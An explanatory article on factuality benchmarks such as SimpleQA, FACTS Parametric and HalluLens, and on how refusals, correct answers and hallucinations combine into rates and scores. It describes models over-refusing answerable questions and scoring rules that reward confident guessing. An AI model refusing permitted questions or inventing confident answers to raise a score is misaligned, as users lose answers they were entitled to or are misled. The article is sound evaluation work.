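# Benchmarks that score correct answers, refusals and hallucinations together

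## Correct answers, refusals and errors, and the rates built from them

A language model can answer a factual question correctly, answer it wrongly, or reply that it does not know. Most factual tests count only the correct answers. Fewer benchmarks (fixed sets of questions with a fixed way of scoring) count all three outcomes, which measures both how many questions a model can answer correctly and what it does when it cannot.

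The usual score is accuracy, the share of all questions that the model answers correctly. It gives zero for both "I don't know" and a confident invention, so models with similar accuracy can differ greatly in how often they give wrong answers. Wei, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*, tested two small models on SimpleQA, their set of 4,326 short factual questions. GPT-4o mini got 8.6% right and Claude 3 Haiku 5.1%. But GPT-4o mini gave a wrong answer to 90.5% of the questions and Claude 3 Haiku to only 19.6%, because Claude 3 Haiku declined to answer three quarters of them. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, add that scoring by accuracy encourages developers to build models that guess.

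### Three outcomes, and sometimes a fourth

Most of these benchmarks use closed-book questions, which the model has to answer from what it learned in training, without a search engine or documents. Each question has one short answer, so that a grader (usually another language model) can compare the reply with a reference answer. One example from Wei and colleagues asks which Dutch player scored an open-play goal against Argentina at the 2022 men's World Cup. "Wout Weghorst" is correct, "Virgil van Dijk" is wrong, and "I don't know the answer to that question" is a refusal, which papers also call an abstention or "not attempted". A hallucination here is a wrong answer that the model gives as if it knew. Replies that hedge between two names need separate rules.

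Some tests add a fourth grade for answers that are right but not precise enough. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, includes a question on the heating value of coal coke in million Btu per short ton, to one decimal place. The reference answer is 24.8, so "25" counts as partly correct and "28.0" as wrong.

Whether a refusal is a fault depends on what the test's designers assume the model has learned. *HalluLens* (2025) treats refusals as failures and calls their share the "false refusal rate", on the grounds that every question is valid and the information is available. In SimpleQA, "I don't know" may be the right reply, because Wei and colleagues describe an ideal model as one that does not attempt questions it is not confident about.

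### Declining for lack of knowledge and declining on safety grounds

A model may also decline because a request looks harmful or breaks a policy. The wording can be nearly identical to a refusal for lack of knowledge, but such a reply is no evidence about what the model knows. *Cannot or Should Not?* (2024) separates refusals into "cannot" and "should not", and *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) separates capacity-based from policy-based reasons. Both "cannot" and "capacity" cover more than missing knowledge, since a model may also lack a skill or a tool. *Know Your Limits* (2024), a survey of the field, gives three grounds for abstaining: the question has no answer, the model is not confident enough, or an answer would conflict with human values. Benchmarks for factual knowledge are mostly concerned with the second. Other benchmarks, including XSTest and OR-Bench, test for excessive caution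 on safety grounds, as *Knowledge Graph Guided Evaluation of Abstention Techniques* (2024) notes.

Knowledge refusals and safety refusals are less separate inside the model than their definitions suggest. Son, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, wrote 213 sets of four matched prompts. In each set, one prompt asks about something invented or unsupported, one makes a similar request about a real and sensitive target, and the other two are close variants that a model should simply answer. They compared the internal activations of six models on these prompts. The shift from answering to refusing pointed in a similar direction for both kinds of refusal, with a cosine similarity of 0.70 to 0.79 at the layer where they agreed best (1 would mean identical directions). A classifier trained to detect safety refusals also detected knowledge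 refusals with 80–86% accuracy, but one trained on knowledge refusals detected safety refusals with only 58–63% accuracy, where chance is 50%. Training that makes a model more cautious about harm might therefore also raise its refusal rate on trivia. The experiment does not test this directly, and its knowledge prompts concern things that do not exist rather than obscure facts.

Safety refusals also affect scores on knowledge tests. In June 2026 Artificial Analysis (2026) tested Claude Fable 5, an Anthropic model whose safeguards can pass a flagged message to another model, Claude Opus 4.8. This happened in about 8% of tasks across the firm's index, mostly on science questions, some of them from AA-Omniscience. The firm kept the substitute answers, so the published score blends two models. According to *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, an article from deeplearning.ai, another tester, Vals AI,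 published one set of scores with the substitute answers and one that treated every refusal as a failure. A benchmark with three outcomes could also count safety refusals as ordinary "I don't know" replies, which would lower the model's accuracy and make it look less prone to hallucination without any change in its knowledge.

### The rates

Let c be the number of correct answers, i the number of wrong ones and a the number of refusals, so the test has n = c + i + a questions. Every figure the benchmarks report is calculated from these counts.

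Two invented models are asked the same 100 questions. The Guesser answers 40 correctly and 50 wrongly, and refuses 10. The Refuser answers 30 correctly and 10 wrongly, and refuses 60.

| Measure | Formula | Guesser | Refuser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | c / n | 40% | 30% |
| Attempt rate (coverage) | (c + i) / n | 90% | 40% |
| Hallucination rate per attempt | i / (c + i) | 55.6% | 25% |
| Hallucination rate per missed question | i / (i + a) | 83.3% | 14.3% |
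| F-score | 2c / (2c + 2i + a) | 42.1% | 42.9% |
| Net score, penalty k = 1 | 100 × (c − ki) / n | −10 | +20 |
| Net score, penalty k = 4 | same | −160 | −10 |
| Net score, penalty k = 9 | same | −410 | −60 |

The Guesser has the higher accuracy, the Refuser does better on both hallucination rates and every net score in the table, and their F-scores are nearly equal. The ranking of real models also depends on the measure. On the page for Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* in November 2026, three different models led on accuracy, hallucination rate and net score.

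Papers and leaderboards call both of the middle rates "hallucination rate", which causes a lot of confusion. The rate per attempt, which HalluLens reports, is the share of the model's answers that are wrong, and it is the rate a reader of the answers would care about. The rate per missed question, which Jackson and colleagues report, covers only the questions the model didn't get right, and is the share of those it answered wrongly instead of declining. A model with 95 correct answers, 5 wrong ones and no refusals scores 5% on the first and 100% on the second. Both figures are correct, because the model got most questions right but declined none of the ones it missed.

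The rate per missed question can appear to improve when a model has only become less useful. Suppose the Refuser declines 10 questions that it used to answer correctly. Its rate per missed question falls from 14.3% to 12.5% (10 out of 80), while its rate per attempt rises from 25% to 33%. Readers can't safely interpret either rate without also knowing the accuracy or the attempt rate.

The other rates can be calculated from accuracy and the attempt rate. If A is accuracy and T the attempt rate, both as fractions of all questions, then wrong answers make up T − A of all questions, (T − A)/T of attempts, and (T − A)/(1 − A) of questions not answered correctly. These formulas help when two papers report different measures. The conversion needs some care when a test has a fourth grade. Jackson and colleagues include partly correct answers in the denominator of their hallucination rate, along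 with refusals, and count them as zero in the net score.

Wei and colleagues propose the F-score as a single number for SimpleQA. It is the harmonic mean of accuracy and the share of attempts that are correct, c/(c + i). The formula in the table is a simplified form of this mean. A harmonic mean is closer to the lower of its two parts than to the higher. A model that answers every question and gets 30% right has an F-score of 30%, while a model that is right in 80% of its attempts needs an accuracy of only about 19% to reach the same score.

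The net score subtracts k points for each wrong answer and gives refusals zero. Jackson and colleagues set k = 1, so a score of 0 means as many correct answers as wrong ones. They also point out that a model that refused every question would score 0, which would have put it fourth of the 36 models they tested. The Refuser in the table has three correct answers for each wrong one, so it would score higher by refusing everything if k were above 3.

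### Break-even confidence

A penalty for errors implies a rule about when to answer. Suppose a model has probability p of being right on some question. If it answers, it earns 1 point with probability p and loses k points with probability 1 − p, so its expected score is

p − k(1 − p).

A refusal earns 0. Answering is better when p − k(1 − p) > 0, that is, when p(1 + k) > k, or

p > k/(k + 1).

The right-hand side is the break-even confidence. With k = 0 it is zero: any answer, however wild, does at least as well as a refusal, and the score is plain accuracy. With k = 1 it is 50%. With k = 4 it is 80%, the setting that Do Rosario, Younes and Pires (2026), in *Why RAGs Hallucinate*, chose for commercial systems that answer from a customer's documents. With k = 9 it is 90%. Wei and colleagues used that last value as an illustration, and none of the models they tested in 2024 was right in 90%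 of its attempts. (Kalai and colleagues' 2025 preprint pairs a threshold of 75% with a penalty of 2. Their own formula gives 3.)

The same rule explains why the two invented models change places in the ranking. The Guesser makes 50 more attempts than the Refuser, which add 10 correct answers and 40 wrong ones, a success rate of 20%. These attempts raise its score only if the break-even confidence is below 20%, which means a penalty of less than a quarter of a point per wrong answer. Plain accuracy has no penalty, so it ranks the Guesser higher. Every penalty in common use is more than a quarter of a point, which puts the Refuser ahead.

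A test can give partial credit for refusals instead of penalizing errors. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) show in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* that a penalty of k points for a wrong answer is equivalent to giving a refusal k/(k + 1) of a point and a wrong answer nothing. A penalty of 3 sets the same incentive as 75% credit for "I don't know", and the two scores differ only by a shift and a change of scale.

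The F-score also has a break-even point, but it changes with the model's current score. If a model turns one refusal into an answer with probability p of being right, the numerator 2c grows by 2p on average and the denominator grows by 1. The F-score therefore rises on average when p is greater than half its present value. Wei and colleagues warn that the measure rewards guessing whenever the model is more than 50% sure, but the threshold is below 50% for any model scoring under 100%, and it is lower for weaker models. The Refuser scores 42.9%, so it gains from guessing whenever it is more than about 21% sure.

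This assumes that p is the model's real chance of being right. Wei and colleagues asked models to state their confidence and found that they consistently overstated it, so a model that applied the rule to its stated confidence would answer too often. Most tests also do not tell the model what k is.

### Exams, the reject option and unanswerable questions

*Check The Scoreboard* (2026), which applies scoring schemes from education to 31 models, traces the plain count of correct answers to Kelly in 1916 and the complaint that it encourages guessing to Guilford in 1936. The standard remedy on a multiple-choice test is negative marking, which deducts 1/(m − 1) of a point for a wrong answer to a question with m options. With four options, the deduction is a third of a point and answering breaks even at 25% confidence, the success rate of a blind guess. Kalai and colleagues list the Indian JEE,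 NEET and GATE exams and older versions of the American SAT, AP and GRE as tests that penalise errors or used to.

The exam penalty does not carry over directly to closed-book questions with free-form answers. It is meant to cancel the expected gain from blind guessing, which is almost zero when there are thousands of possible answers, so the formula would give a penalty near zero. A penalty of 1, 4 or 9 instead has to represent how much worse a false answer is than no answer, which depends on who is asking and why.

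*Check The Scoreboard* also describes confidence-based marking, in which the student gives a confidence level with each answer. A low-confidence answer earns 1 point if right and 0 if wrong, a medium one earns 2 or loses 2, and a high one earns 3 or loses 6. Using the same comparison of expected scores as above, medium is the best choice when the chance of being right is between two thirds and 80%, and high is best above 80%.

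In machine learning, the corresponding idea is the reject option, which lets a classifier decline to label a case. *Classification with Reject Option* (2025) dates it to work by C.-K. Chow in 1957, though the usual citation for the rule is his 1970 paper. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives Chow's rule, which is to label a case only when the probability of being right exceeds 1 − d, where d is the loss for a rejection and the loss for an error is 1. This is equivalent to the k/(k + 1) rule with d = 1/(k + 1), so a rejection loss of 0.2 corresponds to a penalty of 4. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes rejecting a case because it is ambiguous from rejecting it because it is unlike anything in the training data. Declining a question about an obscure fact is more like the second kind of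 rejection.

c@1, a measure from question-answering research that Peñas and Rodrigo discussed in 2011, gives each unanswered question a credit equal to the system's accuracy. *A Survey on Legal Question Answering Systems* (2021) recommends the idea for legal work, where a wrong answer does more harm than no answer. The Refuser scores 48% on c@1, and the Guesser scores 44%.

Datasets with unanswerable questions came next. Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang (2018), in *Know What You Don't Know*, added more than 50,000 of them to SQuAD, a reading test in which the system must find the answer in a given paragraph. Crowdworkers wrote the new questions to look answerable even though the paragraph did not contain the answer. One strong system scored 86% on the old version and 66% on the new one. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2023) applied the approach to language models with SelfAware,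 a set of 2,337 answerable questions and 1,032 that three annotators all judged unanswerable, for instance because science has reached no consensus. In both datasets, the question determines whether a refusal is correct. For a closed-book question about an established fact, it depends on whether the model has retained the fact from its training.

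## SimpleQA and its successors at Google

OpenAI released SimpleQA in October 2024. Google researchers have since built two tests that use its three grades. SimpleQA Verified is a cleaned selection of SimpleQA's questions, and FACTS Parametric has new ones. All three tests are closed-book.

### Writing and checking the questions

Human annotators, whom Wei and colleagues call AI trainers, wrote the questions. Each question needed a single answer that would not change over time, and the trainer linked a web page supporting that answer. Asking where Barack and Michelle Obama met was too vague, because "Chicago" and the name of a law firm would both be right. A trainer had to ask specifically for the city or the company instead. Every question also had to be answerable as of the end of 2023.

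The questions had to be hard for OpenAI's own models. The trainer graded four model replies to each draft question and wrote a new question if none was wrong. For most of the project, all four replies came from versions of GPT-4. Towards the end, one came from GPT-3.5 instead, which let in some easier questions for small models.

Under this rule, a question that all four models declined did not qualify, however hard it was, because no model had answered it wrongly. SimpleQA therefore contains only questions that at least one OpenAI model got wrong when it could have declined, which probably explains part of the high error counts of OpenAI's models. Wei and colleagues also tested Anthropic's Claude models as a check and found that they scored low too, so the questions are hard in general. But that check concerns accuracy, and it does not show how much of the gap in wrong answers between the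 two companies' models comes from how the trainers chose the questions.

A second trainer then answered each question without seeing the first answer. The team kept the question only if the two answers agreed and the trainers' sources came from at least two websites. To check the finished set, a third trainer answered 1,000 of its questions, and the grader marked 56 of those answers wrong. Wei and colleagues reviewed all 56 and attributed 15 to grader mistakes and 13 to trainer mistakes. The other 28 questions were faulty because the wording was ambiguous, there was more than one right answer, or reputable sites contradicted each other (on the date Nixon retired from the Naval Reserve, for instance). The team estimated the error rate of the whole set at about 3%.

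SimpleQA's grader is a ChatGPT model. It marks a reply correct if the reply contains the whole reference answer and nothing that contradicts it. Any contradiction makes the reply incorrect, even if it is hedged. "Not attempted" covers all other replies, not only "I don't know". For example, it applies when the tested model names one of Barack Obama's daughters and says it is unsure about the other, or answers "around 100k" when the reference is 120k. The SimpleQA team read 300 graded replies, 100 for each grade, and disagreed with the grader on two.

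### The results of 2024

Wei and colleagues tested eight models, all of which newer ones have long since replaced. The figures are percentages.

| Model | Refused | Correct | Wrong | F-score | Correct, of attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | 75.3 | 5.1 | 19.6 | 8.2 | 20.6 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 75.0 | 5.7 | 19.3 | 9.2 | 22.9 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 39.6 | 23.5 | 36.9 | 29.3 | 38.8 |
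| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 35.0 | 28.9 | 36.1 | 35.0 | 44.5 |
| o1-preview | 9.2 | 42.7 | 48.1 | 44.8 | 47.0 |
| o1-mini | 28.5 | 8.1 | 63.4 | 9.4 | 11.3 |
| GPT-4o | 1.0 | 38.2 | 60.8 | 38.4 | 38.6 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.9 | 8.6 | 90.5 | 8.6 | 8.7 |

(The paper prints 38.0 for GPT-4o's share of correct attempts. Its own counts give 38.6.)

The two GPT-4o models answered nearly every question, while every Claude model declined at least a third. Out of every 100 questions, GPT-4o attempted 34 more than Claude 3.5 Sonnet and got about 9 more right and 25 more wrong, yet their F-scores differ by only 3.4 points.

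OpenAI's two o1 models, which reason at length before they reply, refused more often than the GPT-4o models. OpenAI's *Introducing SimpleQA* (2024) suggests that reasoning may help a model recognise when it does not know the answer. The o1-preview results fit this explanation, since that model gave more correct answers and fewer wrong ones than GPT-4o. The o1-mini results support it less. That model declined 28 more questions in every 100 than GPT-4o mini, but 89% of the answers it gave were still wrong, compared with 91% for GPT-4o mini.

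### Two tests of calibration

Wei and colleagues also measured calibration, the match between a model's confidence and how often it is right. In one test, they asked four OpenAI models for a best guess and a confidence between 0% and 100%, sorted the answers into 15 bins by stated confidence, and compared confidence with accuracy. Accuracy rose with stated confidence but stayed well below it. In the other test, they asked each question 100 times with the usual randomness and took the most frequent answer. Accuracy rose with frequency for every model. For o1-preview, accuracy and frequency were roughly equal, so an answer that came up in 60 of 100 runs was right about 60% of the time. The larger models were better calibrated in both tests.

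The consistency of a model's answers was thus a better indicator of whether they were correct than the confidence percentage it stated, at least for o1-preview. A developer could in principle use that consistency to decide when the model should decline, but this would require running each question many times. The team grouped answers by exact text, so "June 24, 1896" and "24 June 1896" would count as different answers. This lowers the measured frequency and makes a model look slightly less overconfident than it is.

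Neither test shows whether a model refuses the right questions, because the prompt asks for a best guess and so pushes the model to answer questions it would normally decline. Calibration in this sense describes the quality of a model's guesses. The "not attempted" column in the table shows how often a model declines when the prompt doesn't ask for a guess.

### What the F-score rewards

Take n questions, of which a model attempts t and answers c correctly. In these terms the F-score is F = 2c/(n + t), and its break-even confidence, half the present score, is the same for any number of extra guesses. If the model replaces m refusals with guesses, and a share q of those guesses is right, the score becomes

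(2c + 2mq) / (n + t + m).

This is higher than before whenever q is greater than c/(n + t), which is F/2.

Claude 3 Haiku had an F-score of 8.2%, so its break-even confidence was 4.1%. If it had guessed at every question it refused and been right one time in ten, its F-score would have risen to 12.6%, and its share of wrong answers would have risen from 19.6% to 87.4%. The break-even for o1-preview was 22.4%, so guesses with the same accuracy would have lowered its score. Rewarding these guesses in the weaker model but not the stronger one is odd for a test of whether models answer only when they are likely to be right.

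If each wrong answer loses k points, answering breaks even when the chance of being right is k/(k + 1), so an F-score of F sets the same incentive as a penalty of k = F/(2 − F). The equivalent penalty is 0.04 points for Claude 3 Haiku and 0.29 for o1-preview, and it reaches a full point only for a model that answers every question correctly.

Wei and colleagues knew of the problem, and thank Adam Kalai, later the first author of *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, for pointing it out. Their appendix proves that a guess with a 50% chance of being right raises the expected F-score, however the model did on the other questions. The proof is correct, but guesses with a lower chance of being right can also raise the score, so the problem is broader than the appendix suggests.

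The SimpleQA paper also proposes a fixed penalty for wrong answers, which it describes as free of the F-score's loophole, although the size of the penalty is "somewhat arbitrary" and depends on the use. On the paper's own data, a penalty of one point per wrong answer would have put all eight models below zero, from −5.4 for o1-preview to −81.9 for GPT-4o mini, so each would have scored higher by refusing every question. The F-score has the advantage here that a model gets no credit for refusing everything, since the score cannot rise above zero without correct answers.

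### SimpleQA Verified

In *SimpleQA Verified*, Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025) cut SimpleQA's 4,326 questions to 1,000. They had found much repetition. For example, 119 questions were about when various Colombian municipalities were founded, which suggests that some trainers kept reusing the same template.

| Reason for removing questions | Removed | Left |
|---|---|---|
| Same source page as another question | 1,231 | 3,095 |
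| Too similar to another question | 431 | 2,664 |
| Source site restricts AI developers' use of its content | 809 | 1,855 |
| Answer type or topic too common | 637 | 1,218 |
| Ambiguous question or conflicting sources | 145 | 1,073 |
| Leading models all answer it correctly | 73 | 1,000 |

Haas and colleagues removed few questions because of wrong answers, despite calling their benchmark SimpleQA Verified. Of the 3,326 questions they discarded, only 145 went because the sources disagreed or the question was ambiguous, though they also corrected some answers and kept those questions. Still, 145 is 12% of the 1,218 questions left at that stage, four times the error rate that Wei and colleagues had estimated. That estimate may still be right, because of how the earlier steps selected questions. When Haas and colleagues had to choose among similar questions, they preferred ones that GPT-4o, Gemini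 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had all answered incorrectly. If a question's reference answer is wrong, all three models are very likely to be marked incorrect, so the earlier steps would have raised the share of faulty questions.

The choice of those three models may also have affected the scores. Haas and colleagues ran 13 models on both versions with the same grader. The average score hardly changed, because the cleaning made the test easier and the preference for hard questions made it harder. But the F-scores of GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 fell by 3.5 to 4.4 points, and all three drops were statistically significant. One of these models had helped select the questions, and the other two succeeded a model that had. Gemini 2.5 Flash also succeeded a model used in the selection, but its score fell by only 1.4 points, which could be due to chance, so the pattern is suggestive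 at best.

The team also rewrote the grader's instructions. To find weak spots, they had the old grader mark each reply ten times and read the replies whose marks varied most. Numerical answers now come with an explicit range. For example, the reference for the number of UN Volunteers serving in 2019 is 8,282, and the grader accepts anything from 8,199 to 8,365. Counts of 50 or less still need an exact match. The other main change is to how the grader treats replies that list several candidates. It used to mark "either Malia and Sasha, or Malia and Jackie" as wrong, but now marks it as "not attempted" unless the model goes on to commit to one of the candidates. The same reply can therefore count as a hallucination on SimpleQA and as a refusal on SimpleQA Verified.

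Gemini 2.5 Pro came first in the 2025 results with an F-score of 55.6%, ahead of GPT-5 at 52.3% and OpenAI's o3 at 51.9%. With 1,000 questions, a score near 50% has a margin of error of about three points either way, so the gap between GPT-5 and o3 is too small to rank them reliably.

Further down the table, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash have nearly the same F-score, 28.3% and 28.2%. Claude Opus 4 declined 64.5% of the questions, answered 19.2% correctly and got 16.3% wrong. Gemini 2.5 Flash declined 3.1%, answered 27.8% correctly and got 69.1% wrong. When Claude Opus 4 did answer, it was right 54% of the time, nearly as often as Gemini 2.5 Pro, while Gemini 2.5 Flash was right 29% of the time. The F-scores alone don't show this difference. OpenAI's o4-mini and GPT-5 mini are another pair with similar F-scores but different behavior.

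### FACTS Parametric

In December 2025 Google published FACTS, a suite of four factuality tests. The closed-book test, "Parametric", is named for the knowledge stored in a model's parameters. Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues (2025) describe in *The FACTS Leaderboard* how they built the test's 2,104 questions. Half are public, and the other half are private so that developers cannot train on them.

The team began with questions that reflect the interests of many users and selected those on the least common topics. The questions are worded like search queries, such as "kevin abstract hometown". Gemini 2.5 Pro, with access to search, drafted an answer to each one, and the team kept only questions for which a Wikipedia page supported the draft. Practically every model is trained on Wikipedia, so the training data of any model tested probably includes the fact. Next, five open-weight models (which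 anyone can download and run) tried the questions without search, and the team dropped every question that at least one of them got right. Three human annotators then checked each remaining question and its answer.

Cheng and colleagues filtered questions with open-weight models so that none of the commercial models compared on the leaderboard would influence the selection. OpenAI kept a question in SimpleQA only if it drew at least one wrong reply, whereas FACTS Parametric could include a question that all five open models declined to answer. This should make FACTS Parametric a fairer test of models that refuse often, because its questions were not chosen for eliciting false answers.

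Gemini 2.5 Pro also grades the replies, which is a more obvious worry because the two top models are Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Pro itself. The team got the same ranking with a panel of Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3 and Grok 4, which is reassuring, though one of the three graders was still Gemini. The grader marks each reply three times, and the published figures average the results. It can also return a fourth grade, "unknown", when it cannot determine whether the reply and reference agree. Such cases must be rare, because dividing accuracy by the share of questions attempted gives a figure within a quarter of a point of the published accuracy on attempts for all 15 models.

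Cheng and colleagues report accuracy as the main figure, along with the "hedging rate" (the refusal rate), "attempted accuracy" (the share of attempts that are correct) and the F-score. They compare o3 and GPT-5 to show why the additional measures matter. o3 has the higher accuracy, 57.0% against 55.7%, but GPT-5 declined 13.3% of the questions and o3 only 1.9%. The remaining answers were wrong, so GPT-5 gave about 10 fewer wrong answers per 100 questions than o3, and 1.3 fewer correct ones. Most users would take that trade, and GPT-5 also has the higher F-score, 59.7% against 57.6%.

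Anthropic's models moved the other way between versions. Claude Opus 4.1 declined 29.9% of the questions, got 33.2% right and got 36.9% wrong. Claude Opus 4.5 declined only 14.0%, yet it got fewer right (30.5%) and more wrong (55.5%).

Six models appear in both papers under the same name, apart from the o4-mini and GPT-5 mini pair. Comparing their results shows how much a model's refusal rate changes from one set of questions to another.

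| Model | SimpleQA Verified: accuracy | Refused | FACTS Parametric: accuracy | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 55.3% | 1.1% | 63.2% | 1.9% |
| o3 | 51.6% | 0.7% | 57.0% | 1.9% |
| GPT-5 | 50.9% | 5.4% | 55.7% | 13.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 39.8% | 0.7% | 51.5% | 3.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 27.8% | 3.1% | 30.6% | 5.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 12.5% | 66.1% | 20.3% | 45.1% |

Models that seldom refuse on one test seldom refuse on the other, and Claude Sonnet 4 refuses very often on both. The refusal rates vary more between the tests than the models' ranking does. GPT-5 refused more than twice as often on FACTS Parametric, although it also got more questions right there, so a model's refusal rate on one benchmark is a poor predictor of its exact rate on another.

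None of this reaches the headline number, the "FACTS Score", which is the average accuracy over the four tests.

### Which figures developers quote in 2026

By the end of 2025, Google itself was already reporting mostly accuracy alone on these benchmarks. Google DeepMind's *FACTS Benchmark Suite* (2025), the post that launched the suite, describes progress on SimpleQA Verified as a rise in accuracy from 54.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 72.1% for Gemini 3 Pro, with no F-score or refusal rate. The March 2026 model card, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite*, gives a single percentage per model for each test, with the new model at 43.3% on SimpleQA Verified and 40.6% on the FACTS suite. Only a separate note on methods mentions that Claude Haiku 4.5 "consistently refused to answer" the SimpleQA Verified questions, so a reader of the card alone could easily attribute that model's result to a lack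 of knowledge. The results tables in Google DeepMind's model cards *Gemini 3.1 Pro* (February 2026) and *Gemini 3.7 Flash* (August 2026) leave out both tests.

The research group Epoch AI runs SimpleQA Verified independently and has gone furthest in keeping refusals out of the results. According to its *SimpleQA Verified* page, it reports plain accuracy because that is easier to interpret. Since August 27, 2026, it has also added an instruction to every question. The instruction begins "This is a guessing game, not a test" and tells the model that a wrong answer carries no penalty. Epoch AI chose the wording after trying nine versions on 12 models. Without the instruction, Claude Haiku 4.5 had declined 82% of the questions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 64% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 2%. With it, the average refusal rate of the models Epoch AI retested fell from 15% to below 1%.

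The instruction makes sense for measuring knowledge, because a model that declines 82% of the questions cannot score above 18%, however much it knows. But the new scores don't show how a model behaves without the instruction, and Epoch AI has withdrawn the old ones. The change also shows how easily a prompt can alter a refusal rate, since a few sentences nearly eliminated refusals.

Sites that collect published scores are a weaker source, and they mostly follow the same practice. Wizwand's *Knowledge Retrieval on SimpleQA* page has only accuracies from February 2026 for the original test, led by Baidu's ERNIE 5.0 at 74.0% and Gemini 3 Pro at 69.3%. For SimpleQA Verified, LLM Stats' *SimpleQA Verified* page had one entry in June 2026, Microsoft's reported 31.0% for MAI-Thinking-1. Such lists can also mix incompatible runs. On the original SimpleQA, LLM Stats puts DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp first at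 97.1%, while Wizwand lists a closely related DeepSeek model at 28.0%. Web search probably explains the gap, since Haas and colleagues found that models with tools score almost perfectly on their version. A score above 90% on either test therefore probably doesn't measure what the model remembers.

One Wizwand page, *Fact-seeking Question Answering on SimpleQA no web*, does give enough data to work out the shares of correct answers, wrong answers and refusals. It lists accuracy and a "hallucination rate" for seven OpenAI models, with figures from December 2025. This rate is evidently the share of all questions that a model answers wrongly, a third meaning of the term besides the rates per attempt and per missed question. o3 has 54% accuracy and a 46% hallucination rate, which leaves no refusals. GPT-5 with reasoning has 55% accuracy and a 40% hallucination rate, so it declined about 5% of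 the questions.

The F-score is still used mainly in research on methods. In *Towards Lightweight Reliability*, Siddiqui, Ononto and colleagues (2026) train a "soft prompt", a short sequence of learned numbers placed before a question, to make two small open models invent less and decline more. They compare it with other methods by F-score on five test sets, including 500 questions from SimpleQA. The F/2 rule makes the F-score an awkward measure here. If a small model has an F-score of 10% on SimpleQA, declining a question raises that score only when the model's chance of being right is below 5%. Training the model to decline whenever it was less than 50% sure would remove many wrong answers but could still lower its F-score.

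## HalluLens and questions drawn from Wikipedia

Yejin Bang, Ziwei Ji and colleagues at Meta and the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology released the *HalluLens* benchmark in April 2025. Unlike SimpleQA, it counts every refusal on its questions about real subjects as a failure, because of how *HalluLens* defines hallucination.

### Factual error and hallucination

Bang and colleagues separate factual errors from hallucinations, which many papers treat as one problem. A factual error conflicts with the world as established sources describe it, while a hallucination conflicts with the model's training data or the text in its prompt. Suppose a model's training data ends in September 2023 and a user asks about the latest Summer Olympics. If the model answers "Tokyo, 2021" after the 2024 Paris Games, it makes a factual error but does not hallucinate, because the answer agrees with its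 training data. Conversely, if a document in the prompt places the 2024 Games on Mars and the user asks where they were held according to the document, "Paris" is a hallucination even though the Games were held there.

HalluLens calls output that conflicts with the prompt "intrinsic" hallucination and output that conflicts with the training data "extrinsic" hallucination. It uses three existing benchmarks to test for the intrinsic kind and adds three new tasks, all of which test for the extrinsic kind.

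To apply this definition, a tester has to know what a model saw in training, which is often impossible to find out. Bang and colleagues therefore use Wikipedia as a stand-in for the training data, assuming that most advanced models have trained on it. If the training data contains the answer to every question, the ideal refusal rate is zero.

The test doesn't fully match the paper's definition of hallucination. Under that definition, an answer that agrees with any part of the training data is not a hallucination, but the grader has only one reference answer, taken from one Wikipedia page, and marks any answer that differs from it as a hallucination. The paper also lists rare, "long-tail" knowledge among the causes of hallucination, and says that a model should ideally recognise the limits of its knowledge and decline to answer. Yet a tenth of the short questions come from the most obscure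 group of pages, and declining to answer them counts as a failure.

HalluLens's short questions resemble SimpleQA's. Wikipedia was a source for about 3,500 of SimpleQA's 4,326 questions, and Bang and colleagues found that the two tests rank models similarly. They suggest that SimpleQA could serve as a rough test of extrinsic hallucination if readers count its "not attempted" replies as false refusals.

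### How PreciseWikiQA makes and grades its questions

PreciseWikiQA is the short-answer task. Its questions include who relieved General Douglas MacArthur in April 1951 and who played flute on "Living in the Material World". A language model writes 5,000 new questions for each test set.

1. **Pages.** The source is GoodWiki, a collection of 44,754 good-quality Wikipedia pages as they stood on September 4, 2023. Bang and colleagues sort them into ten bins by harmonic centrality, a measure of how easily a reader can reach a page by following links. It is the sum of 1/d over all other pages, where d is the number of links on the shortest path from that page. They use it as a proxy for how often a page's content appears in training data. Bin 0 is the hardest and bin 9 the easiest, and they draw 500 pages from each.
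2. **Question.** They pick one section of each page at random. Llama 3.1 70B, a Meta model, reads it and writes a concise question that the section alone can answer, with a single answer of one word or phrase.
3. **Answer.** In a separate step, the same model sees the question and the section and either answers or returns "unanswerable", in which case it has to write a new question. A filter removes questions whose answers run to more than ten words.
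4. **Refusal check.** The tested model replies without access to the page. Llama 3.1 70B then judges whether the reply is a refusal.
5. **Correctness check.** If the reply is not a refusal, the same grader compares it with the reference answer and returns "correct", "incorrect" or "unverifiable". Both of the last two count as hallucinations, on the grounds that every question has an answer.

The order of the two checks matters for replies that dispute the question. In one example from the grader's instructions, the question is which team the cyclist Anna van der Breggen joined in 2014. The chatbot replies that she joined no team that marked a turning point, that it could find no information about one, and that more context would help. The instructions class this as an attempt, though many readers would call it a refusal. The reply then goes on to the correctness check, which it is very unlikely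 to pass.

Human annotators checked 250 of the generated answers against the source text. They found 243 (97.2%) correct and two partly correct, and could not verify the other five. (The paper gives 0.02% for this last group, but five out of 250 is 2%.) Because the annotators used only the source text, they would miss any question with a second right answer elsewhere, a fault the SimpleQA team found in its own questions.

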